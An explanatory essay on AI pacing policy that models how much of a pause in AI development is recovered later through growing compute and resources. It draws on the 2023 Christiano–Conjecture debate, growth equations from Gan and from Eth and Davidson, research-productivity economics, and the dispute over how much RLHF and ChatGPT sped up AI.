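# How much of a slowdown in AI is made up later by faster progress

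## The question, and the estimate that started it

A slowdown in AI is any measure that makes AI improve more slowly than it otherwise would. A pause is a slowdown that stops progress for a set time. Governments could impose a slowdown by law, and companies could agree on one or adopt one alone. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, used the term broadly to cover a general fall in funding, a shift of researchers from dangerous projects to safer ones, and a halt to some category of work until developers have good reason to think it safe.

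People who favour a slowdown in AI mostly want time, whether for safety research, for legislation or for society to adjust. A year's pause may give them less than a year, because the resources for AI progress keep building up while developers are paused. Chip makers bring out better chips, investors' money accumulates, students finish their training, and ideas that somebody would have tried during the year are still there to try. Once the pause ends, developers can use all of this at once and may advance faster than before. A twelve-month pause might then delay powerful AI by only six months, or even two.

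### Measuring the delay

Suppose that AI would ordinarily reach some fixed level of capability, such as doing any office job as well as a person, 36 months from now. A fixed level of this kind, whose arrival date one compares with and without the slowdown, is a milestone. Now suppose that all developers pause today for 12 months and then resume. On the day they resume, AI is 12 months behind its usual course, and that is the initial delay. If AI then reaches the milestone in month 42 instead of month 36, the net delay is 6 months. The recovered share is the part of the initial delay that developers have made up by then:

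recovered share = 1 − (net delay ÷ initial delay) = 1 − (6 ÷ 12) = one half

To get there, they had to make 36 months of ordinary progress in the 30 months after the pause, which is 20% faster on average.

The initial delay can be shorter than the slowdown. Developers who work at half speed for a year end it 6 months behind. How much of the delay they later make up also depends on the milestone. If developers paused completely for a year, AI would reach a level originally due in month 13 nearly a year late, because they would have had almost no time to catch up. The same pause might delay a level due in ten years by only a few weeks.

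Arguments about recovery rely mostly on two ideas. One is low-hanging fruit, meaning improvements that are easy to find, which researchers tend to find first, leaving the harder ones for later. A field that has made no progress for a year has more of these easy improvements left than it would otherwise have had. The other is overhang, a stock of unused means of progress that allows a quick advance once a restriction ends. The stock can consist of money, known or obvious ideas, or compute, which is the chips and computing time that developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and had permission. The post adds that an overhang leads to fast progress only if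 the restriction ends suddenly or developers find a way round it.

### The two limiting cases

AI Impacts uses two simplified models to mark the ends of the range of possibilities. In the first, progress resumes from where it stopped and at its old rate, so every later milestone is delayed by the full length of the pause. In the second, developers jump back to the curve AI would have followed without the pause as soon as it ends, so the only milestones delayed are those that would have come during the pause or just after it.

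The post illustrates the range with an abstract graph. Time runs along the horizontal axis, and the vertical axis can stand for capability or for the size of the largest training run. One curve is the default without a pause. After a pause with no overhang, the curve follows the shape of the default but stays to the right of it for good. With near-full overhang it climbs steeply until it has all but rejoined the default, and with some overhang it runs between the two. The graph carries no numbers, but the example above supplies them:

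| Course of events | Milestone reached | Net delay | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | month 36 | none | does not apply |
| Pause, old rate afterwards | month 48 | 12 months | none |
| Pause, partial catching up | month 42 | 6 months | one half |
| Pause, return to the default curve | month 36 | none | all |

AI Impacts says the truth is somewhere in the middle but doesn't say where. It suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of compute. If it would have been only a little weaker, compute accounts for nearly all the progress, and a developer coming out of a pause could catch up by buying a bigger training run. If it would have been much weaker, most of the gain between 2018 and 2023 came from what researchers learned along the way, and a pause would interrupt that learning.

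There are good reasons to doubt that AI progress would return completely to the curve after a pause. A team does better on a very large training run if it did one a tenth the size the year before. Better models also bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, produce useful data and speed up research, and a pause holds back all of these sources of further progress.

### The dispute of February 2023

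Among the reasons Grace had heard for not slowing AI down, she listed the idea that faster progress now might force later progress to be "correspondingly slower". Taken literally, this implies full recovery, meaning that faster progress later would make up for all of a slowdown. The numerical version of the idea came two months later, from an argument about whether safety researchers should ever speed AI up.

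The AI safety company Conjecture opened the debate with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which criticized two justifications for advancing AI capabilities. One was that somebody else would soon do the same work anyway. The other was that researchers should draw out the abilities of existing systems early, so that no overhang of untapped abilities builds up and surprises people later. Conjecture took both from the writings of Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

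Conjecture replied to the overhang argument by saying that nobody can close an overhang without discovering capabilities sooner, and that small early gains compound. A graph in its post showed two exponential curves, and the one nudged upwards early on crossed the line marked as lethal much sooner. If this were right, a year gained now would bring AI to that line more than a year earlier, and a year lost now would delay it by more than a year.

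Several readers objected to the graph in the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, and their objection fixes the baseline. Suppose capability C grows at a rate proportional to itself, so that dC/dt = kC. A discovery that instantly doubles C moves the whole field ahead by one doubling time, which is (ln 2)/k. Ten years later, capability is far higher than it would have been without the discovery, but the field is still exactly one doubling time ahead, so each later milestone arrives earlier by only that amount. One reader pointed out that the supposedly small nudge in the graph amounted to between a third and a half of all the time remaining.

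A defender of the post argued that a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, compounding at 20% a year, is worth far more than $2 billion after a decade. It would be worth about $12.4 billion, but if the rest of the field's investment also grows at 20% a year, that too multiplies by 6.2, and the lead measured in months doesn't change. Conjecture's conclusion needs faster-than-exponential growth, such as growth whose rate rises as AI improves. One commenter allowed that such a model might support it. For plain exponential growth, the sensible starting assumption is that there is no recovery and the curve shifts sideways, so a month gained or lost today is still a month gained or lost at the end.

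### Christiano's half

Christiano thought that the sideways shift overstated the effect. He commented in the same discussion that faster AI progress now tends to lead to slower progress later, and called this "a really strong bet". As an example, he said that making AI look a year better today might bring the overall timeline forward by only half a year.

His reason was that several processes drive AI progress, and most of them follow their own schedules. Investors increase their spending gradually, chips improve from one generation to the next, people need years to train in the field, companies need time to build products, and other lines of AI research continue at their own speed. Impressive AI speeds all of these up by attracting money and talent, but each still takes time. If next year's model appeared today, it would therefore move them ahead by less than a full year. The world would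 still have this year's chips, budgets and engineers, and the next advance would have to wait for them to catch up.

The same reasoning also applies to a slowdown. Suppose two worlds differ only in that AI is a year ahead today in one of them. If that world reaches the milestone half a year sooner, then relative to it, the slower world has an initial delay of 12 months and a net delay of 6 months, so it has recovered half of the initial delay.

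Reversing Christiano's estimate assumes that the slowdown holds back only AI systems. He was talking about how good AI looks, which a clever training technique can change while chip factories and universities carry on as before. The estimate of one half therefore fits a slowdown that leaves those other processes running. A measure that also stopped chip factories from being built, or drove students out of the field, would stop some of the processes that the recovery depends on.

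Christiano introduced the half as "a very plausible view", without data or an explicit model. His comment also gives an example that fits it. He guessed that if somebody had built GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, in 2010, AI might have reached the level of early 2023 in about 2018. He thought further scaling would have gone more slowly because researchers would already have made the easy improvements and would already have been doing bigger training runs. The ten-year head start would have shrunk to about five years, which is again a half. The agreement shows that he was consistent, but it is not further evidence, since both estimates come from the same intuition.

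A companion comment in the thread points to a larger recovery, at least for measures that affect only research. It puts research on AI capabilities at less than 30% of everything that brings powerful AI closer, with the rest coming from sources such as better chips, experience with products and a growing skilled workforce. If these contributions simply added up, losing a year of research alone would delay powerful AI by less than four months. The actual delay should be longer, because research results also attract money and people.

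Only one reply cited data, and the data pointed the other way. A commenter from AI Impacts described unpublished work comparing two models of technological progress. In one, an underlying trend depends only on the date, and individual advances scatter around it, so a big advance today says little about where the technology will be in ten years. In the other, there is no trend. Advances come at random times and in random sizes, and each one leaves the technology permanently further along. These are statistical versions of the two limiting cases. If the trend model were right, progress should be slower for a while after an unusually large advance. The group saw no such slowdown in records of AI and other technologies.

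That counts against Christiano, but only weakly. The commenter called the work "super preliminary", with a small and probably incomplete dataset and no rigorous statistics, but still guessed that Christiano was right. The commenter favoured a model that the group had not tested, in which researchers draw advances from a limited stock without replacing them. This is the same idea as low-hanging fruit, and it would give a partial recovery.

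Christiano split the disagreement into two questions: how much of a slowdown is made up later, and how valuable time is now compared with later. People who agree that half of a delay disappears can still disagree about a pause. Some might support it because the remaining half is worth having, while others might oppose it because the months lost to faster progress later are the ones in which safety researchers would have had the most to work with. Christiano leaned towards valuing later time more, and noted that if later years are worth twice as much as present ones, losing half of the delay exactly cancels the benefit of the pause. He guessed in 2023 that faster progress still did net harm, but less than people would think if they ignored the recovery.

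### Why it matters in late 2026

For three years, people discussed this mostly on internet forums. Then, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately pacing AI, or choosing how fast the most advanced systems improve. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that summer that the industry might have to pace itself. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he hoped that slowing down would buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He was hoping for a net delay, so if Christiano's estimate of half is right, AI would first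 have to fall two to four years behind its usual course.

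## Why progress speeds up after a pause, and by how much

Christiano based his estimate of one half on judgment rather than a model. A very simple model can show where a recovery would come from and how large it could be. Its main result is that developers catch up because their resources grow while they wait, and that a stock of easy ideas alone doesn't recover any lost time.

In the model, AI reaches a milestone once developers have done a fixed total amount of research work. The amount they do each month depends on their research input, which is the compute, researchers and AI assistance going into AI research at the time. A pause cuts the work to zero for a while. The pace of progress afterwards depends on how much input developers have when they resume.

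### Research input that stands still

If developers return from a 12-month pause with the same chips and staff, they make progress at their old rate, so every later milestone arrives 12 months late, as in the first of AI Impacts' two limiting cases.

This holds even if the easiest discoveries are made first. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) shows why with a toy model in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and progress is measured in papers. At the start, one system writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two systems. In the version where progress fizzles out, the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. The three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the number of papers needed triples each time while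 the number of systems only doubles.

Their example has no pause, but one can add 12 months of idleness at the start:

| Doubling of efficiency | Papers needed | No pause | Pause, same chips | Pause, twice the chips afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | month 2 | month 14 | month 13 |
| Second | 6 | month 5 | month 17 | month 14.5 |
| Third | 18 | month 9.5 | month 21.5 | month 16.75 |

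With the same chips, every doubling comes exactly 12 months late, even though the easy papers come first. The field goes through the same steps in the same order and at the same pace, but a year later. Because the early steps are quicker, it moves faster after the pause than it would have at that date without one. In month 14 it completes a doubling that took two months, whereas without the pause it would have been in the middle of one that takes almost seven. So the limited stock of ideas that the AI Impacts commenter favoured lets the field make up lost months only if research input also grows.

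The last column shows the effect of extra input, in this case a stock of chips that doubles during the pause, so that every step takes half as long as before. The net delay is 11 months at the first doubling and 7.25 months at the third.

### Research input that keeps growing

AI developers' resources usually keep growing, rather than doubling once and then staying level. Suppose the input available for research grows at a steady rate g, and keeps growing through a pause of length d. Nobody does AI research during the pause, but the new chips and people are available when it ends.

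Set today's input at 1, so that input at time t is e^(gt). Take a milestone that would ordinarily arrive at time s, counted from the start of the pause. The work it requires is all the input between now and then, which adds up to

(e^(gs) − 1) ÷ g

With the pause, work begins only at time d. By some later time t, developers have done

(e^(gt) − e^(gd)) ÷ g

They reach the milestone when the two amounts are equal, which happens when e^(gt) = e^(gs) + e^(gd) − 1. Taking logarithms and subtracting s gives the delay:

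net delay = (1/g) × ln(1 + e^(−gs) × (e^(gd) − 1))

The formula comes from an equation in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a paper on rules for pacing AI. Gan modelled a laboratory that can pause at any date while its compute keeps growing, and the formula here is the special case where the pause starts today.

If input doubles every year and the pause lasts 12 months, the formula simplifies to log₂(1 + 2^(−s)), with s and the result both in years. Gan's illustrative scenario has this growth rate. Compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. The table also gives the net delay for faster and slower growth. All the figures are calculated from the model, not measured in a real pause.

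| Milestone due | Arrives, input doubling yearly | Net delay | Recovered share | Net delay, doubling every 6 months | Net delay, doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| month 12 | month 19.0 | 7.0 months | 42% | 4.8 months | 8.9 months |
| month 18 | month 23.2 | 5.2 months | 56% | 2.8 months | 7.6 months |
| month 24 | month 27.9 | 3.9 months | 68% | 1.5 months | 6.5 months |
| month 36 | month 38.0 | 2.0 months | 83% | 0.4 months | 4.7 months |

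You can check a row by adding up the work. One unit is a year of research at today's input. Input quadruples over the two years to month 24, so the milestone due then takes (4 − 1) ÷ 0.693, or 4.33 units. After the pause, developers start in month 12 with twice today's input and reach five times today's input by month 27.9. In that time they do (5 − 2) ÷ 0.693 units, which is also 4.33.

In the first row, developers resume with twice the resources they had when they stopped, and those resources keep growing, so the year of work they postponed takes them seven months.

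With yearly doubling, developers recover half of the delay by the time they reach a milestone originally due about 15 months after the pause began. They recover less for milestones due sooner, and the very next advance after the pause is still a full 12 months late. For distant milestones, the net delay falls by about half with each additional year, reaching 16 days for a milestone originally due five years after the pause began.

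Faster progress later makes up a smaller share of a longer pause. A one-year pause starting today delays a milestone due in month 36 by two months, while a two-year pause delays it by 5.5 months, because developers would have done more work in the second year than in the first. For the same reason, a pause that starts later causes a longer delay. A one-year pause starting two years from now delays the same milestone by seven months.

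### Why the difficulty of each step drops out

Nothing in the formula describes how hard AI research is. To see why, it helps to look at the equation from which Gan starts:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the capability of the best AI, K is total compute, and x is the share of compute used for capability research. The exponent ε describes how strongly research speed responds to compute, and is one half in the scenario. φ(F) is the speed of research at capability F for a given amount of compute. It covers everything that depends on the level AI has reached, including how hard the next step is and how much current AI systems can help.

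Dividing both sides by φ(F) puts everything that depends on the level on the left and everything that depends on the date on the right:

dF ÷ φ(F) = (xK)^ε dt

Adding up the left side between today's level and the milestone gives the same total with or without a pause. The difficulty of the steps determines that total, and so helps determine when the milestone would arrive without a pause. Anyone with an estimate of that date can work out the net delay without knowing anything more about difficulty.

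This holds even if AI speeds up its own development. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at practically everything. Research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the end as at the start, and AI makes the second half of its progress in the last three months. A 12-month pause at the start would delay reaching the final level by 5.2 months. The delay would be the same if AI had progressed at a constant pace over the 18 months.

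The growth rate g in the formula must include only growth that continues while AI itself stands still. Research speed in the scenario rises 28-fold over the 18 months, but only a factor of 2.8 comes from more compute. The other factor of 10 comes from AI getting better at research, which a pause would stop. Using the full 28-fold rise to calculate g would therefore greatly overestimate the recovery.

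### When only part of the growth continues

A pause may also slow the growth of chips, money or staff. Suppose that during a pause of length d, research input grows at only a fraction p of its usual rate g, then returns to g. When developers resume, they have e^(pgd) times the input they started with instead of e^(gd) times. Their resources then stay (1 − p) × d behind the usual schedule. For example, if growth runs at half its usual rate during a one-year pause, their resources stay six months behind.

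The milestone arrives at

t = d + (1/g) × ln(1 + e^(−pgd) × (e^(gs) − 1))

For a distant milestone, nearly all of the work happens long after the pause, when only the lateness of resources still matters. The net delay then approaches (1 − p) × d, so the share of the delay that developers recover approaches p, the fraction of growth that continued during the pause.

With yearly doubling and a 12-month pause during which growth continues at half its usual rate, the net delay is 9.3 months for a milestone due in month 12, 7.7 months for one due in month 24 and 6.9 months for one due in month 36. The delay is 6.2 months for a milestone due in month 60 and never falls below six months.

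Christiano's estimate of one half can therefore mean two things. If research input keeps growing as usual during a pause, the recovered share reaches half after about 15 months and eventually rises to nearly everything. If only half of that growth continues, developers never recover more than half. For powerful AI that was five years away, full growth would give a recovered share of 96%, so expecting only half by then implies that a pause stops about half of the usual growth in research input.

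Progress speeds up after a pause only if developers also use the extra resources. Gan points out that a laboratory resuming a year late could follow its old path, reaching every milestone exactly a year late, by giving one eighth of its compute to capability research instead of one half. Its compute has quadrupled during the year, so one eighth is now as much as one half was before the pause. A regulator could therefore preserve the whole delay by controlling how fast research compute grows after a pause.

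The same arithmetic applies to a partial slowdown. Suppose input doubles yearly and developers do half of their usual work for one year. They end the year 5.0 months behind. With constant input they would be six months behind, but when input is growing, most of a year's work falls in its later months. If work then returns to normal, a milestone due in month 24 arrives 2.0 months late. The delay doesn't shrink this way if the limit stays in force. In one of Gan's examples, a rule holds capability research to 7.7% of compute instead of 50%, and 18 months of progress takes 30 months. If the rule continued, the delay would keep growing for later milestones, up to about 16 months.

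A different model gives a partial delay without any growth in resources. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, adds up three sources of capability: investment, chip efficiency and software efficiency. Each is a fixed pool of possible gains, and before takeoff developers use up the same small percentage of what remains in each pool every year. Suppose a pause stops only the software gains for a year, and software makes up half of what remains in the three pools. The post's equations then imply that every later milestone before takeoff comes about six months late. Yearly software gains are larger after the pause because more of the pool is left, but the delay stays at six months. It is shorter than a year only because the other two sources kept adding capability during the pause. A commenter objected that the pool of money isn't fixed, since world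 spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years. Growth of that kind would produce further catching up.

### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

Difficulty drops out of the formula, so the low-hanging fruit that features so much in this debate matters only indirectly, as evidence about what has been driving progress.

Economists describe diminishing returns in research with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

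(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, the level of a technology. I is research input, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how fast improvements get harder. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same research input produces. The exponent λ describes how much progress rises with research input at any one time. If λ is 1, twice the input gives twice the progress, and if λ is one half, it gives about 1.4 times as much.

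Erdil and colleagues solve the equation and get

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ × (the sum of I^λ from t₁ to t₂)

where the sum is an integral over time. This is the accumulation rule again, as a technology reaches a given level once enough input has gone into it. The exponent β affects only the total that a milestone requires. The growth rate g in the net-delay formula is the growth rate of input multiplied by λ.

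In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues collected the best-known measurements of diminishing returns. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of 35% a year, but by 2014 sustaining that rate took 18 times as much research effort. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year in the chip industry and by about 5% a year for crop seeds. In the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while research productivity fell 41-fold. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), which discusses the controversy over these results, describes this decline as a halving every 13 years.

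The chip figures help to choose between two explanations of steady exponential progress. In the first, the plain exponential growth of the 2023 debate, progress needs no increase in effort, and a year's pause permanently delays everything by a year. In the second, improvements keep getting harder, and research effort grows just fast enough to compensate. Both give the same curve if work is never interrupted, but they differ after a pause, because under the second explanation research effort can keep growing during the pause. If chip researchers had stayed as productive as they were in 1971, 18 times the effort should have made chips improve 18 times as fast. The growth rate barely changed, which is good evidence for the second explanation in that industry.

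Recovery can take much longer when research effort grows slowly. Research effort on chips grew by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, and with λ equal to 1, developers would have needed about ten years to recover half of a one-year pause, even if the industry had kept hiring and investing as usual throughout. For the US economy, where research effort grew by 4.3% a year, it would have taken about 16 years. The 15 months in the AI example come entirely from the assumption that effective research input doubles every year.

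Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to US productivity figures for 1948 to 2014 to estimate r, the ratio λ/β, which measures how many times a technology doubles for each doubling of research input. They obtained about 0.25, close to the 0.32 implied by the central estimate of Bloom and colleagues. But productivity and research input both rose so steadily that it is almost impossible to estimate λ and β separately. The correlation between the two series is 0.974, so the 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations.

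The uncertainty about λ matters for the size of the recovery because the net delay depends on λ and, once λ is known, doesn't depend on r. The best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out at the usual level of significance that λ is zero, in which case research input as measured would have no effect on progress and more of it would recover nothing. The more natural explanation is that the data measure the relevant research badly, and they don't conclude that research is useless. Still, these data are too weak to show that added input speeds up progress, so anyone who believes it does has to rely on other reasons.

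Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r for AI software that are much higher than those for the economy. The central estimates are 1.4 for computer vision (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. After allowing for improvements that these figures miss, such as better ways of using a trained model, they guess that r for AI software is between 1 and 4.

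With a higher r, a given net delay means a larger loss of capability, but the delay itself is no shorter. If research input doubles yearly and progress has settled into a steady trend, a field with an r of 0.25 that is a year behind has technology 1.2 times worse than it would have been. With an r of 1.4, its technology is 2.6 times worse.

Eth and Davidson also note that their computer vision figure uses the number of researchers as the research input, even though compute for experiments was growing over the same years and may have been responsible for much of the progress. If so, recovery depends mostly on whether chips keep accumulating during a pause, and less on the number of trained researchers.

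### What the model leaves out

The extra resources may be less useful at first than the formula assumes. When many researchers work on the same problems at once, they duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes." Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind. A constant λ can allow for this duplication, and the square root in Gan's scenario already does. But Bloom and colleagues note that duplication is probably worse when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. The end of a pause is an extreme case, because research goes from nothing to twice its former level almost overnight. The first milestones would then come later than in the table.

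Some steps also take time regardless of resources. A laboratory has to finish training one model before it can learn from it and train the next, and Eth and Davidson list training runs that last for months as one of the main obstacles to very fast progress. For example, according to the formula, developers reach the milestone due in month 24 15.9 months after a one-year pause ends. If the milestone requires a chain of training runs and tests that takes at least 18 months, they can't reach it before month 30, and the net delay is six months instead of 3.9. More efficient training methods might shorten the chain, but developers would have to find them first.

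Experience is harder to quantify. The model treats a new chip as equally useful to a team that spent the past year running large clusters and to one that spent it waiting. But a team that resumes work on a cluster several times larger than any it has used may waste part of it. Small experiments can replace some of this experience. Eth and Davidson mention that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Those properties change smoothly with scale, so the result is weaker evidence about hardware failures or abilities that appear only in large models.

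The recovery could also be larger than in the model, which assumes that developers do no useful work during a pause and that any input they don't use is lost. Real researchers could read, plan and work out theory, and companies could save money during the pause and spend it afterwards. Both would help developers restart faster than growth in their resources alone would.

The result depends most on the assumption that resources grow independently of AI progress. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate under every rule, and lists this as a limitation. But AI companies' revenue and investment depend partly on better models. If a pause leads customers or investors to spend less, research input grows more slowly during the pause, and that part of the delay is permanent unless later spending makes up the difference.

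## Holding back a single idea: the dispute over RLHF

In the simple model of catching up, all AI research stops at once. No researcher can cause that alone, but any researcher can choose not to develop a promising idea while the rest of the field continues. Safety researchers have argued about this case mainly because of RLHF, which some of them developed to make AI safer and which then helped turn language models into popular products.

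In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good example answers.

Christiano began working on RLHF full-time at OpenAI in 2017. Until then, most machine-learning researchers he talked to had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He tried RLHF that year on language models that used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019 and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

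### Why Christiano thought it changed little

By January 2023, critics were saying that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that if safety researchers had not worked on RLHF, others would have invented it or used a substitute. He argued that imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with the most obvious faults. RLHF also became more useful as models improved, which gave more people a reason to invent it.

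Christiano expected most of any time gained by holding back RLHF to be lost later. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, then reacted more abruptly once they noticed what the models could do. Companies would have raised their spending more slowly at first, then faster from a lower base. He thought it much better for the training run that produces transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a company that has only reached $1 billion may still be able to increase its spending tenfold quickly.

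He wrote that these effects "claw back most of the benefits" of avoiding RLHF, which is more than the half he suggested a month later for AI progress in general. In the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, he treated RLHF differently because it is fairly obvious and has a short lead time, as does chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. If the field had missed these ideas, he argued, it would have caught up especially fast, perhaps by going straight to a more advanced version.

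In a footnote he added to his post much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

One critic replied that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work couldn't have helped safety either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. On this view, how replaceable the work was depends on how long the field would have gone without the idea and what it would have lost in the meantime.

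### Which ideas the field recovers quickly

Suppose an idea doubles the efficiency with which developers use compute, and nobody thinks of it for two years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, compute doubles in about six months, so the field stays about six months behind until somebody finds the idea. Developers can then apply it to all the chips and models that exist by that point, and most of the delay disappears at once. Only the indirect losses remain, such as lost investment and follow-up research.

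RLHF fits this pattern because it depended heavily on progress elsewhere. It did little for the LSTM models of 2017. Christiano had hoped to move on quickly to more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, but most of them didn't work well even with GPT-3. He had underestimated how large a model they needed by a factor of about a hundred. In hindsight, he thought the fact that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF was a fairly strong argument against his work. Somebody who invented it in 2022 would have started with much better models and avoided years of disappointing experiments. Chain-of-thought prompting is even easier to recover, since a user can try it by typing an instruction.

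The field would take longer to recover an idea that needs years of engineering, that many other discoveries build on, or that looks unimpressive in small trials. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is a good candidate. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with various improvements removed and found that most of the improvements increased efficiency less than twofold. They attributed 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

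By their estimate, the transformer alone made training 352 times as efficient at the scale of 2023. Compute budgets were growing 4.1-fold a year, so developers would have needed just over four years of that growth to make up for its absence. The efficiency estimate is extrapolated from very small models, and the four-year figure assumes that nobody would have found a substitute. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold between two levels of performance, so researchers who tried it only on a small scale could easily have underrated it.

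### How much time ChatGPT cost

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged Christiano in the comments on his post. Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come. He believed another product, probably GPT-4, would soon have shown them.

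Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, counting spending inside large technology companies. Christiano had been using a narrower definition, but he accepted that the $10 billion was an increase of 2–5% on Habryka's. He guessed that this would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

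| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | 2–5% of the total | about the same, with some chance of far more because of the race |
| Effect of each extra dollar | about average | 3 to 5 times the average, because more of it goes directly towards general AI |
| Without ChatGPT | much of the money comes a little later | much of the money doesn't come |
| Net delay | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

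Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka added the rest because ChatGPT might have greatly changed the race and because he expected the extra money to attract more. Both were guessing, and Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about how much more an AI company's dollar counts.

How long the extra investment lasts matters even more. Suppose research input doubles every year and rises in proportion to investment, and powerful AI is four years away. In the simple model, a lasting increase of 2–5% then brings it forward by 1.4 to 3.4 weeks, but an increase that lasts only one year brings it forward by less than two days. Even with Habryka's multiplier, the one-year increase brings it forward by about a week at most. His estimate therefore holds only if ChatGPT raised investment permanently. Christiano called replaceability a "huge correction term"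 and said it made more sense to ask how many dollars had moved forward in time, and how far.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on the public and investors without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought that effect forward by 15 weeks. Christiano's estimate implies that powerful AI would arrive sooner by 7% to 27% of that time, and Habryka's implies at least half. The top of Habryka's range is plausible only if, without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have come later or had less effect. Neither is far-fetched. OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT, as Willison (2025) recalled from a Forbes report, and its president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it."

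These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF accounts for only part of them. Habryka put its share at half or more, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano compared two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained with RLHF and one without, and saw only a modest difference. But OpenAI had still used human ratings to train the second model, which learned to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest. The comparison suggests that developers could have done without full RLHF, but it can't show how they would have managed if nobody had thought of training on human ratings.

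Habryka found a better test in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, alarmed users with hostile replies. He relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, and he considered the result commercially unviable. Another participant blamed careless training, since Sydney often repeated itself and older models without RLHF didn't. Habryka thought that was plausible too. Someone in the thread also suggested that RLHF does little to improve good answers but prevents more of the bad ones. If so, RLHF may have affected companies' willingness to release AI more than it affected what AI could do.

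Habryka also wanted to see companies without ties to Christiano's team adopt RLHF independently. The closest case is Anthropic, which trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Amodei later said the company had wanted to avoid starting an arms race and had lost its market lead as a result, NDTV reported. OpenAI started that race anyway, six to nine months after Anthropic trained its model, so one company's restraint delayed the race by months at most. Because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the case can't show how quickly outsiders would have found the same method.

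### Conjecture's objections

Conjecture disputed the assumption that somebody else would soon have had the same idea. Markets adopt good ideas quickly only when many well-informed people compete, and before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier of AI and they faced little commercial pressure. Most of the researchers Christiano consulted before 2017 had dismissed training on human judgments, which supports this argument. Still, his conversations with people at OpenAI at the time led him to think that someone was almost certain to try reinforcement learning on language models.

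Conjecture's larger claim was that the language-model approach was an accident of history. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had drawn attention to the gains from making models bigger. Without those two models, researchers might have worked on systems of explicit symbols and rules, or divided problems among many small LSTMs. If so, missing an idea could change the field's direction instead of putting it behind on a path where it could later catch up.

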